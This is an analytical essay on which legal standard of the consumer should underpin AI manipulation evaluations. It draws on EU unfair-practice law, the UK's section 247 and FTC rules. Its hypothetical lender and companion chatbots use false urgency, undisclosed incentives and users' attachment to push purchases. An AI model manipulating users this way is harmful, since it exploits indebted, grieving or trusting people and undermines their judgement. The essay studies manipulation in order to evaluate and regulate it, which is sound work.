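# Which legal standard of the consumer should define manipulation in AI evaluations

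## How a legal picture of the consumer enters a test for manipulation

Manipulation evaluations test whether an AI system, usually a chatbot, influences people by bypassing their judgement. AI companies have begun to publish results from them alongside new models, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. Courts and legislators have worked on the same problem for much longer, in the rules on advertising, selling and advice. Those rules all rest on some picture of the person being influenced, though the picture varies. A manipulation evaluation needs such a picture too, even if its designers never think of choosing one as a legal question.

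Suppose a lender runs a budgeting chatbot and earns more on one loan than on any other, which the chatbot has never mentioned. The chatbot messages its users that the rate on this loan ends at midnight, and that they have worried about money for long enough. Most adults would ignore the message. A user who is two months behind on the rent, awake and with nobody to ask, might sign. Another user, who is neither poor nor lonely, signs because they have followed the chatbot's advice for a year and it has always seemed sound.

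The wording is the same in all three cases. The message is harmless if judged by how most adults react, but it looks much worse if judged by how the indebted user reacts. For the user who trusts the chatbot, the reaction hardly matters compared with how the lender used that trust.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about a choice. Laws and evaluations set its boundaries differently. Google DeepMind's evaluation takes its terms from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), which compares manipulation with related kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and lets them weigh these themselves. Coercion uses open threats. Deception means planting a false belief, and the paper treats it as a special case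 of manipulation because much manipulation involves no falsehood.

In the lender's case, a chatbot that sets out the interest rate and the total cost is persuading. Inventing the midnight deadline would be deception. If the deadline is real, but the chatbot brings it up late at night next to a remark about the user's worries, the message may be manipulative even if every word is true. Threatening to freeze the user's account would be coercion. Real conversations mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client's body.

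There is also no agreed definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions and finds that they draw on different combinations of four ideas: whether training rewards the system for changing people (incentives), whether the system plans to do so (intent), whether the person fails to notice (covertness), and whether the person ends up worse off (harm). Inspecting the system alone can't settle covertness or harm, because both also depend on the person. For example, a retired bank manager may quickly notice a sales motive that a seventeen-year-old misses.

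The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues has a similar gap. It classifies an output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making, but it doesn't specify which people. A taxonomy can leave this open, but a test used to decide which systems are acceptable has to specify it.

### What an evaluation measures

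An AI evaluation is a repeatable test consisting of a set of prompts or tasks, a rule for scoring what the model does, and often a pass mark, the result at which the evaluator declares the system acceptable. Some manipulation evaluations score only the model's output, while others have people interact with the model. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

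In their public policy task, each participant first rated their view of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which followed hidden instructions to argue for one side. The rest turned over information cards that were also slanted. Afterwards, everyone rated their view again and could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a fictitious civic organisation.

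A study like this measures propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues measure it as the share of responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. A second language model identifies the cues. Efficacy is how far a model changes what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues report it as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome after the chat divided by the odds of the same outcome after the cards. If, hypothetically, 45 of 100 people switch sides after chatting and 30 of 100 after reading cards, the odds are 45/55 and 30/70, and the ratio is about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards.

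Propensity is much easier to measure than efficacy, but it isn't a reliable substitute. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues when the researchers explicitly told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. The number of people it influenced did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

Efficacy depends on who is in the sample. Suppose the lender's message goes to 1,000 users, 50 of whom are behind on their bills, and it persuades 20 of those 50 to take the loan and nobody else. The effect over the whole sample is two percentage points, which an evaluator might well consider acceptable. The subgroup effect, meaning the efficacy measured within one defined group, is forty points.

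Measuring propensity by counting manipulative cues also depends on a picture of the consumer. The counting needs no audience, but whoever chose the cues had to imagine a reader whom guilt or urgency would sway. The list also does little for a user who trusts the chatbot. "This loan suits you" contains no guilt, fear or false deadline, and the problem is that the lender hasn't disclosed what it earns from the loan.

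### What a legal standard fixes

Before anyone collects data, a legal standard of the consumer determines whose reaction counts, how strong the effect on that person must be, and who has to prove it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, the EU's general law on how businesses may treat consumers. The relevant effect is material distortion, which means impairing a consumer's ability to decide so much that they make a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must be a transactional decision, meaning a decision on whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, including a decision to do nothing. The EU Court of Justice's *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) extended the term to any decision directly related to whether to purchase, so it covers steps before payment.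 Britain has kept this idea since leaving the EU. According to *Unfair commercial practices*, guidance from its Competition and Markets Authority, one of the two main types of unfair practice is unfair only if it is likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision.

Material distortion has two parts, an impaired ability to decide and a changed choice. The changed choice must be one the person "would not otherwise have made", a counterfactual that experiments usually estimate with a control group. Efficacy figures therefore give evidence of a changed choice, but they don't show that anything impaired the person's ability to decide, because a good argument also changes minds. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may pick up both kinds of influence. Propensity figures give some evidence of impairment, but that evidence is only as good as the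 list of cues. An evaluation needs to report both figures to test both parts of material distortion.

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), a practice can be unfair even if it is only likely to distort consumers' decisions materially. Authorities can prohibit an imminent practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. This makes the directive a more natural model for testing an AI system before release than a rule that applies only after someone has been harmed.

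The UCPD leaves the burden of proof to national law. In an evaluation, the null hypothesis plays a similar role, because it is the assumption that stands unless the data overturn it. Akbulut and colleagues start, as experimenters normally do, by assuming that the type of material people see makes no difference to the outcome. If the sample is small or the results are noisy, that assumption survives and the model gets the benefit of the doubt. A court that presumed an abuse of trust would do the opposite and require the adviser to rebut that presumption.

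The law offers three definitions of the consumer that a test for manipulation could use. The first is EU law's average consumer, a hypothetical person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. A practice that would not sway this person generally passes the test, even if it sways some real people.

The vulnerable consumer is the average member of a group that is foreseeably more susceptible to a practice than consumers in general. The business is responsible for that group's reaction if it could reasonably have foreseen it.

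In a relationship of trust, one party relies on another's guidance, so courts scrutinise what the trusted party gains from the relationship. The person who relies need not be weak or gullible.

### Consumer law and equity

The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer are concepts from consumer law, which is mostly statute and mostly about traders and purchases. *AI and Consumer Protection* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, traces consumer law to the spread of mass consumption, with European countries adopting protective rules mainly from the 1950s. Many of those national laws were meant to protect a weaker party. The European institutions took an interest from the 1970s and passed their first binding instruments in the 1980s. Because they were building a common market, they came to focus instead on a rational consumer who can choose according to their own preferences,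 provided the seller supplies enough information. This history helps explain the average consumer standard, which is partly a device for letting goods and advertising cross borders.

The relationship of trust comes from equity, an older body of law made by judges. In medieval England, people who could get no justice from the ordinary courts petitioned the king's Lord Chancellor. This practice grew into the Court of Chancery, which asked whether a defendant could keep a gain in good conscience. Parliament merged the two sets of courts in the 1870s, but equity's doctrines still apply in England and other common-law countries. Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts set aside transactions obtained by abusing influence over another person. Fiduciary duty requires trustees, solicitors and certain others to act loyally for another person and avoid conflicts of interest.

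A claim in equity does not require a trader or a consumer, and a typical defendant is a nephew who gets a dependent aunt to sign over her house. The judges in such a case look at the actual relationship and at what the nephew took from it, rather than asking how a hypothetical aunt would have reacted.

The term "undue influence" causes trouble because it means different things in the UCPD and in equity. In the UCPD, it means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The equitable doctrine can apply without any pressure, when one person relied on another. The directive also leaves the validity of contracts to other law. In Ireland, an EU member with a common-law system, a regulator could pursue a lender for an unfair practice while the borrower asked a court to set aside the loan,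 and the two would have to prove different things.

### Influence without a purchase

Both bodies of law developed around money and property, but many of the worries about chatbots involve neither. Someone who turns against a policy after a conversation with Akbulut and colleagues' model has not made a transactional decision about a product, and the recitals of the UCPD confine it to practices directly related to influencing such decisions.

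Emotional dependence is harder to classify. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that people are less likely to take advice from someone they don't trust, so trust in a chatbot is itself what makes a user vulnerable. A chatbot acting as a therapist or companion could deepen a user's low mood over weeks, months or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook's evidence of actual harm consists largely of individual cases, such as a user with an eating disorder who received weight-loss advice, and these show that the harm can occur but not how often. The equitable doctrine of undue influence would also be hard to apply, because it lets a court undo a gift or a contract, and a user who has become isolated and depressed may have made neither.

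EU law may soon reach a little further. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), or DFA, is a regulation proposed on 11 November 2026 that would replace the UCPD if adopted. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission accepts that the older framework predates the data and attention economy, and counts mental and physical wellbeing among the things now at risk. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that Article 3(3) would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision. In their view, this codifies an interpretation that has already emerged under the UCPD. On that reading, a companion app that makes users feel guilty for logging off is influencing a transactional decision, even if they spend no money.

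The legal test still does not cover a voter whom a chatbot talks out of a political view but who would have gone on using the chatbot anyway, because that voter has made no decision about a product. The DFA's proposed ban on manipulative interfaces seems to have the same limit. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, quotes Article 10(1) as covering designs likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters think of manipulation as one way of distorting economic behaviour, though the text is open to argument and Parliament and Council have yet to take positions.

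An evaluator who cares about votes or loneliness can therefore borrow only part of a legal standard. The standard's picture of the person still works well enough, since it makes sense to ask whether an average, vulnerable or trusting user would have changed their mind. But the evaluator has to replace the transactional decision with another, such as how to vote or whether to ring a friend instead of opening the app, and justify the replacement on grounds other than consumer law. A system could deserve to fail such a test even if its provider had broken none of the legal rules that the test's picture of the user came from.

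## The average-consumer standard

Under the general clause of the UCPD, an authority can stop a practice as unfair if the trader fell short of professional diligence and the practice materially distorted, or was likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice that meets only one of these conditions is lawful under this clause. For example, the clause allows a message that changes every consumer's behaviour if the trader exercised professional diligence.

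### The test, step by step

Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice, good faith in the trader's field, or both. For the lender's chatbot, a court would ask whether an honest lender would send a sales message late at night and attach it to a remark about the user's money worries. Companies have only recently started selling through chatbots, so the court would have little settled practice to compare with. Recital 20 helps somewhat, because it treats a sector's mandatory rules as evidence of what diligence requires. Consumer credit has many such rules, far more than companion apps do.

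The court then has to imagine how the average consumer would react. Article 5 specifies the average consumer "whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed", so the court has to consider the audience. People who download a budgeting app, for example, probably worry about money more than the average adult does.

Under the directive, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it impairs the consumer's ability to decide and "thereby" changes the consumer's transactional decision, so the impairment must cause the change. An evaluation may not establish this link even if it finds that a model often appeals to guilt and that many participants changed their minds, because those participants may not be the ones who received the appeals.

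The European Parliament and Council added specific rules for misleading and aggressive practices, which they considered by far the most common kinds of unfair commercial practice. These rules don't separately require a breach of professional diligence, but they still depend on whether the practice would change the average consumer's decision. For instance, hiding a chatbot's commercial purpose may be a misleading omission if the purpose isn't apparent from the context.

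An aggressive practice significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. To decide whether a trader used any of these, courts consider the timing of the practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune. This is awkward because courts consider a particular person's misfortune when judging the effect on a hypothetical consumer's freedom of choice. A court would have to resolve this mismatch if a chatbot read about a user's rent arrears and then offered a loan.

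The average-consumer test does not apply to some practices. Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush a decision. If the lender invented the midnight deadline, an authority could act without asking how anyone would react to it.

### From an egg box to recital 18

The formula for the average consumer comes from a dispute over eggs that the German company Gut Springenheide sold as "6-grain-10 fresh eggs". *The Average Consumer, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the Cognitive Revolution* (Incardona and Poncibò, 2007) recounts that six kinds of cereal made up 60% of the hens' feed mix, and that each pack contained a slip of paper praising the feed's effect on the eggs. The German authorities thought this misled buyers, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked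 the EU Court of Justice how to decide.

In 1998 the Court of Justice ruled that the national court must consider the "presumed expectations" of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. A judge can presume these expectations without measuring them, but if the judge found the question particularly difficult, EU law did not rule out using a consumer poll or an expert's report as guidance. The Court took the same position on surveys in a later case about a cosmetic with the word "lifting" in its name.

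Schebesta and Purnhagen (2020), in *Island or Ocean*, trace the average consumer to the principle of proportionality in the rules on free movement of goods. A country that bans a product because a few buyers might misread the label also shuts out the foreign firms that make it, and the average-consumer standard gave the Court a way to find such a ban excessive. The standard now protects consumers, but it therefore began as a limit on how far national law could do so. It has since spread widely. In research up to May 2019, Schebesta and Purnhagen count 156 EU cases with the average consumer in the operative part of the judgment.

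In the UCPD, the formula appears in recital 18, in the explanatory text before the binding articles. The articles use the term "average consumer" repeatedly without defining it. Recital 18 adds that courts should consider social, cultural and linguistic factors, and that the test "is not a statistical test". National courts and authorities have to use their own judgement to determine the consumer's typical reaction.

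An experiment cannot identify the average consumer by measuring a sample mean, however precisely. A judge could clear the lender even though many participants in a test took the loan, reasoning that a circumspect person would have checked the rate first. A judge could also rule against the lender with no data. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the case law, argues that judges are ultimately deciding how much protection consumers should have, and that a more realistic picture of behaviour cannot settle this.

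The UCPD does not seem to treat the average consumer as something to measure, but other laws can. Schebesta and Purnhagen point to the EU regulation on food information, which requires producers who show nutrition information in a form other than words and numbers to have "scientifically valid evidence" that the average consumer understands it. Legislators could require the same of chatbot providers.

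### Cognitive biases and *Compass Banca*

Scholars had complained for years that the average consumer is more rational than real consumers, and in 2024 the Court of Justice had to respond in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca. Between 2015 and 2018, Compass Banca offered its loan customers optional insurance covering personal events, such as illness, that were unrelated to the loan. Customers who bought it signed both contracts at the same time. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, concluded that many customers mistook the loan and the insurance for a single offer.

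The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024), the bank thought this disproportionate and proposed instead to contact customers after seven days, check that they still wanted the policy and pay the premium for that week. The authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect bounded rationality. According to this theory, people often decide without all the relevant information, and the way a trader frames a choice can change what they prefer.

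An Advocate General gives the Court an independent, non-binding opinion before the judges rule. Emiliou argued that "reasonably" observant does not mean perfectly observant, and that the average consumer may decide rationally in one situation but be unable to in another, for example when buying compulsively or under emotional stress. The bank had argued that because the directive protects vulnerable groups separately, everyone else must count as rational. Emiliou rejected this, partly because legislators would hardly have banned practices that distort consumers' behaviour if they believed that consumers always act rationally.

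The judges were more cautious. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) explains that the Court kept the old formula. Under the Court's reading, a "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, which does not include the details of the particular deal, and a "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still have cognitive biases. However, the influence of a bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. The court or authority must find it "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects such a consumer enough to materially distort their behaviour.

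The Court also held that framing is not aggressive merely because it is likely to create a bias, since framing alone involves no pressure. It could still be misleading if it gave customers the impression that they couldn't get the loan without the insurance. According to *Who is the average consumer?*, the Court referred here to the applicants' need for money, the complexity of the contracts, the simultaneous offers and the short time for deciding. These factors go well beyond cognitive biases and suggest that the average consumer of a loan is someone who needs money and has little time, which makes the standard less demanding than the formula alone implies.

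The ruling is a further reason not to rely on propensity alone in a manipulation evaluation. A model's responses that are full of false urgency appeal to a known bias, but the Court would ask whether they distort behaviour in the setting where people actually encounter them. A controlled experiment is the natural way to test this, but the Court did not require one, and under recital 18 a judge may treat distortion as "duly established" on judgement alone. Hinrichs and De Hert consider the threshold rather high and expect national courts to disagree about which cases meet it.

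### What national courts do with the standard

*The National Lives of EU Consumer Standards* (Esposito, Grochowski and colleagues, December 2025) reports a review of case law in 19 jurisdictions, including EU member states, Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Serbia. It found that national readings of the average consumer broadly match those of the EU Court. Judges mostly spell out what common sense would tell a shopper about how markets work or about a type of product.

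The reviewers found that national courts depart from EU case law in two ways. First, some reduce or remove protection for buyers they regard as above average, such as people who buy luxury goods or sophisticated financial products, although EU case law contains no such exception. This could matter for AI systems sold to confident users. Such a court might give the customer of an AI investment assistant less protection than the user of a budgeting app, although the investor may understand the assistant no better. Second, national courts often expect consumers to read less of the fine print than the EU Court does, which works in the consumer's favour.

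National judges also rarely use the directive's concept of the vulnerable consumer. They tend instead to apply a targeted version of the average consumer or to refer to consumers' weakness in general. Esposito and colleagues suggest that judges could take account of behavioural research by asking how much effort a consumer should have to make. This test suits chatbots quite well, because a judge doesn't need to know about framing effects to ask whether a user should have to search three weeks of conversation to find out who pays for the advice.

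### Targeted groups in Europe and the United States

When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, Article 5 replaces the average consumer with the average member of that group. Recital 18 gives children as its example, but the group need not be weak. The same rule would apply to an app marketed only to accountants, where it would probably help the trader.

American law has a similar rule. The 1983 policy statement on deception from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choices. If a practice mainly targets one group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's perspective. The statement contrasts terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, with doctors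 reading an advertisement for a prescription drug.

The reasonable-consumer standard departed from an older, more protective view. In 1942, a federal appeals court held that the law protects a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous" (quoted in Cohen 2020, *Bringing Down the Average*). Under the 1983 statement, the law protects those people only if a reasonable member of the audience would have made the same mistake.

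The American test is easier to meet than the European one in one respect. A misleading point only has to be likely to affect the consumer's choice, whereas the UCPD requires a changed decision or the likelihood of one. But the FTC's deception test covers fewer practices. If the lender's deadline is real and nothing in the message misleads, the FTC would have to rely on its separate power over unfair practices, however badly the chatbot timed the message.

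Surveys are common evidence in American advertising cases, especially when one company sues another over a claim that is literally true but misleading. The FTC can often decide what an advertisement conveys by reading it, much as a European judge can. That may become harder now that people no longer all see the same television commercial. Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) quotes Ceren Canal Aruoba, a managing director at a consulting firm, who expects courts to need more surveys as companies target ever smaller segments of the market.

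### An average of one

Lauren Willis, a law professor whom Bloomberg Law also interviewed, says that companies can now deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways". A chatbot can take this further, because two of its users may never read the same sentence. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Directive 2005/29/EC* (2021) suggests that authorities may assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person who received it, though the guidance does not bind the courts.

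It is unclear what "the average consumer" means when a chatbot is addressing a single user. If the test is how that user actually reacted, the law would protect even very credulous people, whom the Court of Justice distinguished from the average consumer in *Compass Banca*. The test could instead be how a reasonably circumspect person would have reacted in that user's position, with the same debts and the same history with the chatbot. This fits the case law better. The average consumer was never a statistical average, so the standard can apply to one user.

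A court could also keep an average by treating the lender's whole arrangement as the practice, with each conversation as an instance of it. The directive's definition of a commercial practice includes a "course of conduct", and the lender gave one model one set of instructions and one product to sell. The court could then ask what happens when the average user uses the system. Experiments with human participants already work in roughly this way, since each participant has their own conversation with the same model.

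An average over conversations hides the few in which the model exploited a user's weakness. Assessing the whole system therefore makes more sense before release, when nobody knows yet who will use it or what they will tell it. Once a user has complained, the authority can consider a specific transcript and person, which makes the Commission's approach workable.

### Legal certainty against realism

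The main argument for the average-consumer standard is that traders need to know in advance what they may do. Recital 12 of the UCPD gives legal certainty as a benefit of having one set of rules across the EU. A company can't check a message against every real reader, so the standard gives it one imagined reader to check against.

The standard also allows ordinary persuasion. Recital 6 allows accepted marketing that influences consumers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the directive permits exaggerations that nobody is supposed to take literally. If marketing were unlawful whenever someone misunderstood it, almost any advertisement would be at risk, and a chatbot could hardly recommend a cheaper electricity tariff safely.

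Persuasiveness is a stronger argument for the average-consumer standard than legal certainty. The broad agreement that Esposito and colleagues found lets a company predict which imagined consumer most courts will use, but it is much harder to predict how that consumer will react to an unfamiliar design. In its *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness*, the European Law Institute says nobody can be sure which dark patterns, meaning manipulative interface designs, the UCPD covers. It argues that this has a massive chilling effect on enforcement, because whoever sues and loses may also have to pay the defendant's costs. This uncertainty mostly benefits dishonest traders.

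A company that satisfies the average-consumer test may still breach national private law. *The ‘Average Consumer’ of EU Law in Domestic Litigation* notes that this law often imposes stricter duties to inform, advise and warn, for example in consumer credit. A lender's chatbot could pass the test under the UCPD and still leave the lender in breach of one of those duties.

The main criticism is that the standard assumes more attention and rationality than people have. Cohen argues that most judges picture someone close to the rational actor of economics textbooks, and that this mistake does the most harm to poor, indebted and elderly people, among others, particularly when they borrow. Cohen cites research in which consumers typically retained no more than a third of the information a business disclosed to them, and in which they judged how expensive a shop was from the prices of three to five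 conspicuous items. None of this evidence concerns chatbots, but it undermines the assumption that consumers who receive the facts will use them.

After *Compass Banca*, no court can insist that the average consumer is free of bias, which answers part of this criticism. Cohen had asked for roughly this, proposing that judges treat the consumer as "less sophisticated" and adjust for biases, financial literacy and circumstances in each case. Proof remains a problem, because a bias counts only if someone shows its effect, and the company usually holds the conversation logs needed to do so. The European consumer group BEUC would rather change the definition itself (*Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, 2025).

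The case for leaving credulous people out also depends on the medium. In guidance that Emiliou quotes, the Commission excludes the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer" because protecting such people would be disproportionate. That is reasonable for an egg box, because every buyer gets the same text and wording it for the most gullible burdens the rest. A chatbot writes a new message for each user. It could drop the deadline for someone who is plainly struggling and keep it for everyone else, which makes protecting credulous people far less burdensome than it was in 1998. But the chatbot would first have to identify who is struggling, and a lender could use the same information to target those people with messages at midnight.

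## The vulnerable-consumer standard

Article 5(3) of the UCPD protects some of the people whom the average-consumer standard leaves out. A court judges a practice by its effect on the average member of a particularly vulnerable group if the practice is likely to materially distort the behaviour of only that group and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would reword the test, but Article 5(3) remains in force for now.

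The article has a limited effect because the other half of the general clause still applies, so the trader must also have fallen short of professional diligence. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) add in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that aiming a sales pitch at vulnerable people is not unfair in itself and gives the seller no extra duty to inform or protect them. (Annex I does ban urging children directly to buy.) Helberger and colleagues see the vulnerable consumer as only a perspective for assessing what a trader did, and one that has had very little influence.

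### The elements of Article 5(3)

Suppose the provider of a general-purpose chatbot has instructed it to promote a yearly subscription. The chatbot tells users that if they upgrade, it will remember everything they have shared. This is true, and most adults ignore the offer. Three users sign up immediately: a twelve-year-old, a man in a manic episode who has not slept for three nights, and a woman whose husband died last week.

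Article 5(3) covers them only if they belong to a "clearly identifiable group". Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, doubts that such groups ever have clear boundaries, since nobody can say exactly when childhood ends or old age begins. Children are still the easiest case. Whether the man is covered depends on what "identifiable" means. A psychiatrist can define his group, but the provider has no list of its members, and he may leave it within weeks. He qualifies if a definition is enough, but if the trader must be able to recognise the group's members, he may qualify only once his messages show his state.

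The word "only" in Article 5(3) causes a separate difficulty. Ondrejová's example is a chocolate advertisement with cartoon characters, which may appeal to children or to anyone who likes chocolate. A chatbot's sales message can sway children, grieving people and lonely people without swaying the average consumer. Read literally, the article does not cover this message, because it distorts the behaviour of several groups, and neither does the average-consumer test. A sensible court would consider each group separately, but the provider could argue for the literal reading.

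The vulnerability must also come from mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The child qualifies by age and the man by mental infirmity. It is less clear whether the widow qualifies, because grief is not an illness. Ondrejová argues that the list is closed because of its wording and because the UCPD fully harmonises national law. The Commission calls the list "indicative only" in its guidance. Recital 19 supports the Commission's reading because the same characteristics follow the words "such as" there, but a recital cannot override an article.

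This disagreement matters less because the listed terms can be read so broadly. Ondrejová counts bereavement as infirmity in a broad sense, citing a 2015 Czech ruling on people arranging a funeral, and also includes someone whose gas boiler breaks down in winter. Credulity is the broadest term, since it covers any group that believes certain claims more readily, for whatever reason. Ondrejová rejects financial distress as a separate ground but lists socially vulnerable people as credulous towards creditors and financial advisers. The budgeting chatbot's indebted user could therefore qualify as vulnerable, but only if a court is willing to classify them as credulous.

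Even then, the court considers the group's average member, not its most susceptible one. An average person in a manic episode may well spend recklessly, so the man has a good case. The average bereaved adult can probably still weigh up a subscription, so a widow who can't is no better protected than a credulous buyer is under the average-consumer test. The child's case depends largely on whether the group is all children or only those of about twelve, because including older teenagers makes the average member more capable.

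The lender's message from the first example raises the same problem. It had a large effect on the 50 users who were behind on their bills, but 30 of them did not sign, so if "average" means typical, the message did not persuade the average member of that group. Unlike a judge, an evaluator has to count how many users were persuaded, and the phrase "average member" doesn't set a threshold for that count.

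### Section 247 of the UK Act

Britain has had its own version of the test since 6 April 2025, in section 247 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. It keeps the foreseeability requirement and the focus on the group's average member but drops most of the other limits. The list of sources of vulnerability is open-ended, and it adds "the circumstances they are in" to age, physical or mental health and credulity. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Technical note* (2025) calls this addition "situational vulnerability". The group no longer has to be clearly identifiable, and the practice can affect other people as well. Parliament also removed the exemption for exaggerated advertising claims and the need to show that a practice impaired anyone's ability to decide. The practice need only be likely to change the average member's transactional decision.

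Treating a consumer's circumstances as a source of vulnerability helps the widow most. The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, lists mourning, divorce and losing a job as examples of relevant circumstances, so nobody has to describe her grief as an infirmity. The indebted borrower no longer has to be classed as gullible, and it no longer matters whether the provider could have identified the people in manic episodes.

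The UCPD's articles on misleading and aggressive practices mention only the average consumer, and Helberger and colleagues note doubts about whether vulnerability plays any role there. Section 247 of the British Act also settles this question, by replacing the average consumer with the average member of the vulnerable group throughout the chapter on unfair trading.

Dropping the impairment requirement makes the law easier to enforce but less useful as a definition of manipulation. According to the CMA, a court would probably judge an advertisement for training courses, aimed at people who have just lost their jobs, from the perspective of someone in that position. A chatbot that recommends an excellent course to such a user will probably change their decision too. The recommendation is lawful unless it is misleading or aggressive or falls short of professional diligence, so only those other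 rules distinguish manipulation from good advice. An evaluator can still take a wider choice of subgroups from section 247.

### From traits to digital vulnerability

Ondrejová reads Article 5(3) as treating vulnerability as a trait that some people have and most do not. Critics reviewed by Helberger and colleagues call this approach stigmatising and patronising. Section 247 allows for a second account, in which ordinary people move in and out of vulnerable situations. Arnold and Schneider (2025), in *The 'Average' Consumer in the Dark Pattern Age*, found some support for this account when they interviewed 95 German shoppers, who thought aloud while making real purchases online. The same countdown timer could be decisive or have no effect, depending on how urgent the purchase was, whether the shopper trusted the seller to deliver and which device they were using. Interviews like these cannot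 show how often people are vulnerable, but they suggest that a fixed list of traits would miss many of the moments when they are.

Helberger and colleagues go further and argue that in digital markets vulnerability is the normal condition. They use "digital vulnerability" to mean a general susceptibility to power imbalances that come from the design of digital services, the continuing relationship between company and user, and the data the company holds. A company can run several versions of an app at once, see which one changes people's behaviour and adjust the app to each user, which amounts to an automated search for weaknesses. The longer someone uses the app, the more the company learns about them and the harder it may be for them to leave.

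One of their examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around catching virtual creatures. Some creatures hatch from eggs, and players can pay for extra incubators. Niantic, the game's developer, can change what hatches, watch how this affects incubator sales, and then discount incubators while the most popular creatures are available. A player doesn't have to be ill, old or gullible for this to work.

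Helberger and colleagues qualify the claim that everyone is vulnerable with a distinction from the philosophical literature. A dispositional vulnerability could take effect in the right circumstances, and an occurrent vulnerability already has. All 1,000 of the lender's users become dispositionally vulnerable once the chatbot starts keeping notes on their worries, even if the lender never uses the notes. After the midnight message, 20 of them are occurrently vulnerable. The risk also varies from person to person, and a user who knows how such systems work is usually harder to mislead.

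### Vulnerability that a chatbot creates

Companion chatbots don't fit the first two accounts well, because a user may have no relevant trait and be in no difficulty when they start using one. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo (2027, in press) uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for those that arise through continuing interaction. Nobody can fully specify these in advance, but the law presupposes stable categories. Companion chatbots imitate empathy and encourage users to confide in them, which Teo thinks can both support and undermine a user's autonomy.

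DiPaola and Calo's *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* recounts that in February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes the companion app Replika, to stop collecting Italian users' data because it believed that children were receiving inappropriate messages. Luka apparently responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone. Overnight, the chatbots began rejecting adults who had paid for this feature, some of whom had formed romantic attachments. Users were so distressed that Luka posted suicide prevention information, and it later restored the feature for those who had come to rely on it.

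Attachment to the product made these adults vulnerable, although they did not belong to any protected group. DiPaola and Calo describe how a company like Luka could exploit its users, for example by encouraging flirtation and then offering erotic chat as a paid extra late at night. They don't claim that Luka set out to exploit anyone, and they give no figures for how many people suffered.

This kind of attachment is hard to fit into Article 5(3), which seems to assume that the vulnerability existed before the practice. Credulity is the most promising basis for including it. Ondrejová accepts that an experienced, educated pet owner can become particularly trusting towards a vet when the animal is seriously ill, and users might similarly believe a companion chatbot more readily than they would believe anyone else. But Ondrejová also excludes people who are simply very trusting and have no recognised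 weakness. The attachment fits more easily under Section 247, because six months of daily conversation with a companion is plausibly a circumstance that someone is in. The relevant person would then be the average user after six months, and a court would learn very little from a test on people who had first used the chatbot that day.

### Objections to a wider standard

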